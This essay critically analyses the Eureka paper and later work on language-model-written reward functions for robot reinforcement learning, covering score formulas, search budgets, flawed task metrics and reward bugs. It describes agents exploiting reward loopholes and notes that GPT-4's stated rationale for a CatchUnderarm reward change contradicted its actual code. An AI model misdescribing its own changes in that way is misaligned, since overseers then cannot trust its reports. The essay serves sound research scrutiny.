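The 83% seems to include ties. It corresponds to 24 of the 29 tasks, and according to the main text, Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the other twenty, which also makes 24.

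The 52% comes from the formula

score = (machine − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where each word stands for the task metric reached by agents trained on that reward, and "sparse" means training directly on the task metric. Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Suppose the sparse reward gives a 5% success rate. If the human reward gives 10% and the machine's 20%, the score is 3, an improvement of 200%. If they give 80% and 90%, the score is 1.13, an improvement of 13%. Both are gains of ten percentage points. The average therefore depends heavily on tasks where the human reward barely works. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet scored 11.98 before the limit applied.

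Eureka's advantage on the two-handed tasks was statistically significant, so luck in the final training runs is an unlikely explanation.

### Four hundred attempts against one

The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the human rewards. PPO's settings favoured these rewards, because the benchmarks' developers had tuned PPO to work well with them and Ma and colleagues left the settings unchanged. GPT-4 probably didn't copy the human rewards, since both benchmarks came out around or after the cut-off date of its training data, and most of its rewards for the Isaac Gym tasks correlated only weakly with the human ones.

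The search gave Eureka an advantage because it could try up to 400 candidate rewards per task, all scored on the metric that decided the comparison, while the human reward stayed fixed. If each candidate independently had only a 1% chance of beating the human reward, the chance that at least one of 400 would do so is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 98%. Eureka's early rewards were worse than the human ones on average, but overtook them in later rounds.

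The human designers also made several attempts. Ma and colleagues reproduce the human reward for PushBlock, in which two hands push two blocks to their goals, and point to its many disabled lines of code as a sign of trial and error. But the code doesn't show how many versions the designers trained, or whether they were trying to maximise the same metric.

Taking the best of ten scores from each training run may also have helped Eureka slightly. Its learning curves were less smooth than those of the human-written rewards, and the highest of ten scores tends to be further above the average when the scores fluctuate more.

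### What happened when GPT-4 revised the human rewards

None of the ablations searched for improvements to the human rewards as extensively as Eureka searched for improvements to its own, but one experiment came close. On several two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues used the human reward as the first candidate and let GPT-4 revise it. The revised rewards beat both the original human rewards and standard Eureka on every task they tried.

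In CatchUnderarm, one hand throws an object to the other. If d is the object's distance from its goal in metres and θ is its rotation away from the goal in radians, the two rewards simplify to

- human: exp(−10d − 0.2θ), with a success rate of 33%;
- revised: exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ), with a success rate of 64%.

GPT-4 kept the formula and changed two constants. In its explanation, it wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term alone, but the new code halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance. The task metric, as listed in the paper, checks only whether the object is within 3 cm of its goal. The revision therefore weakened the rotation requirement, which the human designer had included but the metric does not measure. Some of the gain may also be luck, since this revision was the best of a batch.

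The human reward for Kettle has a more serious fault. The robot should hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and pour. Once the fingertips of both hands are close to the handles, the reward adds a term, 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance in metres from the spout to the bucket's handle. The term is negative when d is more than 0.25, so the robot can then earn more by keeping one hand slightly too far from its handle for the term to apply. In the training log, the term's average was sometimes below zero. GPT-4 replaced the term with 5(1 − 2d), which stays positive up to half a metre, and changed the weights of the other terms. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%.

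Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them. Both examples fit that view, but CatchUnderarm also fits the simpler explanation that nobody had tuned the constants for this metric. A search over the constants of each human reward, using the same number of training runs as Eureka (400), would show how much of Eureka's advantage came from writing new formulas.

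### Faults in the task metrics

The task metrics have some of the same faults as the rewards. According to the paper's list of tasks:

- Kettle counts as a success when the spout is within 5 cm of the bucket, whether or not any water has been poured.
- PushBlock gives half credit if only the left block reaches its goal, and nothing if only the right one does.
- DoorOpenInward has a description, which GPT-4 received, that asks for an open door to be closed. Its metric requires the door handles to be more than 0.5 apart, which suggests an open door.
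- Ant and Humanoid measure only progress towards the target, so gait doesn't count.

Ma and colleagues judged both kinds of reward by these metrics, but only Eureka used them to choose its reward. Eureka could therefore benefit from a loophole in the metrics that the human designer had never tried to exploit.

The Eureka paper acknowledges that the method needs a task metric and that some goals, such as a stable gait, are hard to express as one. For Humanoid, the researchers replaced the training log with a person's comments. The robot first moved in squat jumps, then waddled like a duck, then hopped on one foot, and the person asked for a correction each time. The resulting gait was slower than that of Eureka's highest-scoring Humanoid and scored lower on the task metric, but most of the 20 people who later compared videos preferred it.

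Ma and colleagues also tested the MuJoCo version of Humanoid, where Eureka's reward produced a forward speed of 7.68 and the official reward 5.92. The official reward also gives a bonus for staying upright and penalises effort, so its designers were not aiming for speed alone. The test came a year before version 5 of the task corrected the survival bonus and restored the contact cost, but the faults it fixed were probably too small to explain the difference.

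### Later systems

Text2Reward, also from 2023, generates dense reward code from a description of the task and a compact summary of its program. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used it as a baseline for a system that designs rewards for a racing game, and compared both with GT Sophy, an earlier racing agent trained on a reward that people had designed. The new system beat GT Sophy in three of ten runs, and Text2Reward did so in one of ten. Without human feedback, only three of the new system's ten agents met the requirements, probably because the others spent too long colliding or off the track.

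*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares human-written rewards with those written by Eureka and by the paper's own system, RDA. RDA shows videos of the trained robot to a model that can interpret images, and the model scores each part of the task and explains what went wrong. The paper also mentions DrEureka, a follow-up to Eureka in which adding safety instructions to the prompt made the rewards harder to exploit.

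The table shows their results on 12 ManiSkill tasks and 4 HumanoidBench tasks. "Alignment" is GPT-4.1's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the robot followed the written instruction.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above RDA | 0.47 |
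| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Lee and colleagues took the human rewards from the benchmarks without repairing or re-tuning them. They trained every policy with SAC, which would put a human reward at a disadvantage if its designer had tuned it for PPO. RDA tried 20 candidates per ManiSkill task and 40 per HumanoidBench task. It could also continue training from the previous round's best policy, so its final policies may have had up to five times as much training. The extra training probably made only a small difference, because adding continued training to Eureka raised success from 0.50 to 0.55 on two test tasks.

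The alignment scores are harder to compare fairly. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. Their instruction for the package task required the humanoid to stand behind the package, keep contact and push it. The human reward scored 0.08 for alignment, but its designers had never seen that instruction. RDA also chose its rewards using a model's ratings of videos, while Eureka and the human designers didn't. The final rating therefore favoured RDA, just as the task metric had favoured Eureka.

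Other papers also use human-written rewards without modifying them. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) takes its human baseline from the default rewards of Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym. *RF-Agent* (2026), which searches a tree of candidate rewards, also uses the benchmarks' own rewards.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared machine-written rewards with hand-written ones whose bonuses they had tuned. They tested mostly small grid puzzles, plus four MuJoCo and robot-arm tasks. Their system lets a language model revise its reward up to three times. The machine-written rewards had higher average scores on seven of 13 tasks and lower ones on six, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest difference was on a puzzle called KeyCorridor, where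 the success rate was 87% with the machine-written reward and 29% with the hand-written one. In a smaller repeat, the machine-written reward's success rate was only 55%.

This is much closer than Eureka's 24 of 29, but tuning may not be the reason, because the tasks were different and the machine wrote at most four rewards per run instead of 400.

### From competitor to judge

Some recent papers compare machine methods only with one another and leave out the human baseline. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let a language model consult the full record of past candidates and decide how to continue the search. The method's success rate on ten Bi-DexHands tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of five other automated methods. *MLREF* (2026) tests its method on 17 Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands tasks and compares it with Eureka and RF-Agent. It runs three complete searches and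 keeps the best one for the final test. These comparisons can rank the search methods, but they don't measure how far any of them is ahead of a well-tuned human reward.

Hand-written rewards have also become the standard for judging machine-written ones. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the hand-written Isaac Gym rewards in place of human preferences to select candidates, and calls this a "noise-free case". Any error in those rewards would affect which candidate is selected.

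*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published reward-design methods on HumanoidBench with equal training budgets, using the benchmark's own reward as the reference. Two of its authors also rated videos of the trained robots. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward on walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In a care task from another benchmark, Assistax, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

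Video ratings have problems too. Raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on Meta-World but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where speed and contact force are hard to judge from video. This is another reason to be cautious about RDA's alignment scores.

### Errors in machine-written rewards

Several of the rewards in *Eureka* contain errors that the paper doesn't discuss. In one task, a hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, equal to exp(−10(ω − 5)) when the speed ω is above 5 and zero otherwise. The penalty is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so above 5 it shrinks as the object spins faster. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after this change, and the reward moved on to the next round.

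Another reward for the same task scored 45% above the human one, although the two had a correlation of −0.26. Ma and colleagues present it as an example of how Eureka can discover counterintuitive principles. The code suggests that a sign error may be responsible. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, and reversing the sign of all four gives the same orientation. GPT-4 multiplied each of the object's numbers by the corresponding number for the goal and added the products to get p. The object is aligned when p is 1 or −1, but the rotation part of the reward, exp(−0.5 × min(p, 1 − p)), differs between the two.

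| p | Rotation away from the goal | Rotation part of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 1.28 |
| −1 | 0° | 1.65 |

An object half a turn away from its goal earns as much as one aligned at p = 1. The agent could still learn the task because the reward is highest at p = −1, where the object is also aligned. The human-written rewards for similar tasks calculate the angle so that it is the same for both signs.

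When GPT-4 revised the Humanoid reward in response to a person's comments, it added a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The code checks whether entries 54 and 55 of the observation are exactly zero, but those entries hold forces at two joints, which should rarely be exactly zero. The penalty would therefore have almost no effect, much like the contact cost that stayed at zero in Ant.

Wang and colleagues found two common kinds of error in their machine-written rewards. The first was giving a small reward for every step of a certain kind. In one puzzle, the agent received 0.02 for each step forward, so it walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The second was misusing the task's program, for example by using the wrong action numbers or referring to fields that don't exist. They also found a few bonuses that were too small to matter.

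| Error | Hand-written example | Machine-written example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit that an agent can keep collecting | hovering with a brick | walking in circles for 0.02 per step |
| A term that has almost no effect | zero contact cost in Ant | the Humanoid's foot penalty |
| A weight that is too small | the ligament penalty of 2017 | weak bonuses in grid puzzles |
| The manner of movement left out | HalfCheetah sliding on its back | a humanoid throwing its package |

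These are largely the same kinds of error. Inventing fields may be more typical of language models, but that error disappeared when Wang and colleagues included complete documentation in the prompt.

The errors that survive in machine-written rewards are likely to differ more from those in hand-written ones. Eureka's search removes candidates that crash or score badly on the task metric, but it does not select against errors that leave the metric unchanged or exploit a fault in it. The errors in the final reward should therefore be mostly harmless to the score and hard to detect from it. Such a reward also lacks the thousands of users who eventually reported the faults in Gym's tasks.

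Telling the model about common errors seems to help. On KeyCorridor, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time when the model revised its rewards using only the training results, and 70.7% when the prompt also listed general errors to avoid. Adding an automatic diagnosis of each reward raised success to 86.7%, but with ten runs per condition, this increase could be due to chance. The diagnosis also raised false alarms. In a separate test with three runs per condition, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched off the check that looks for high reward combined with low success.
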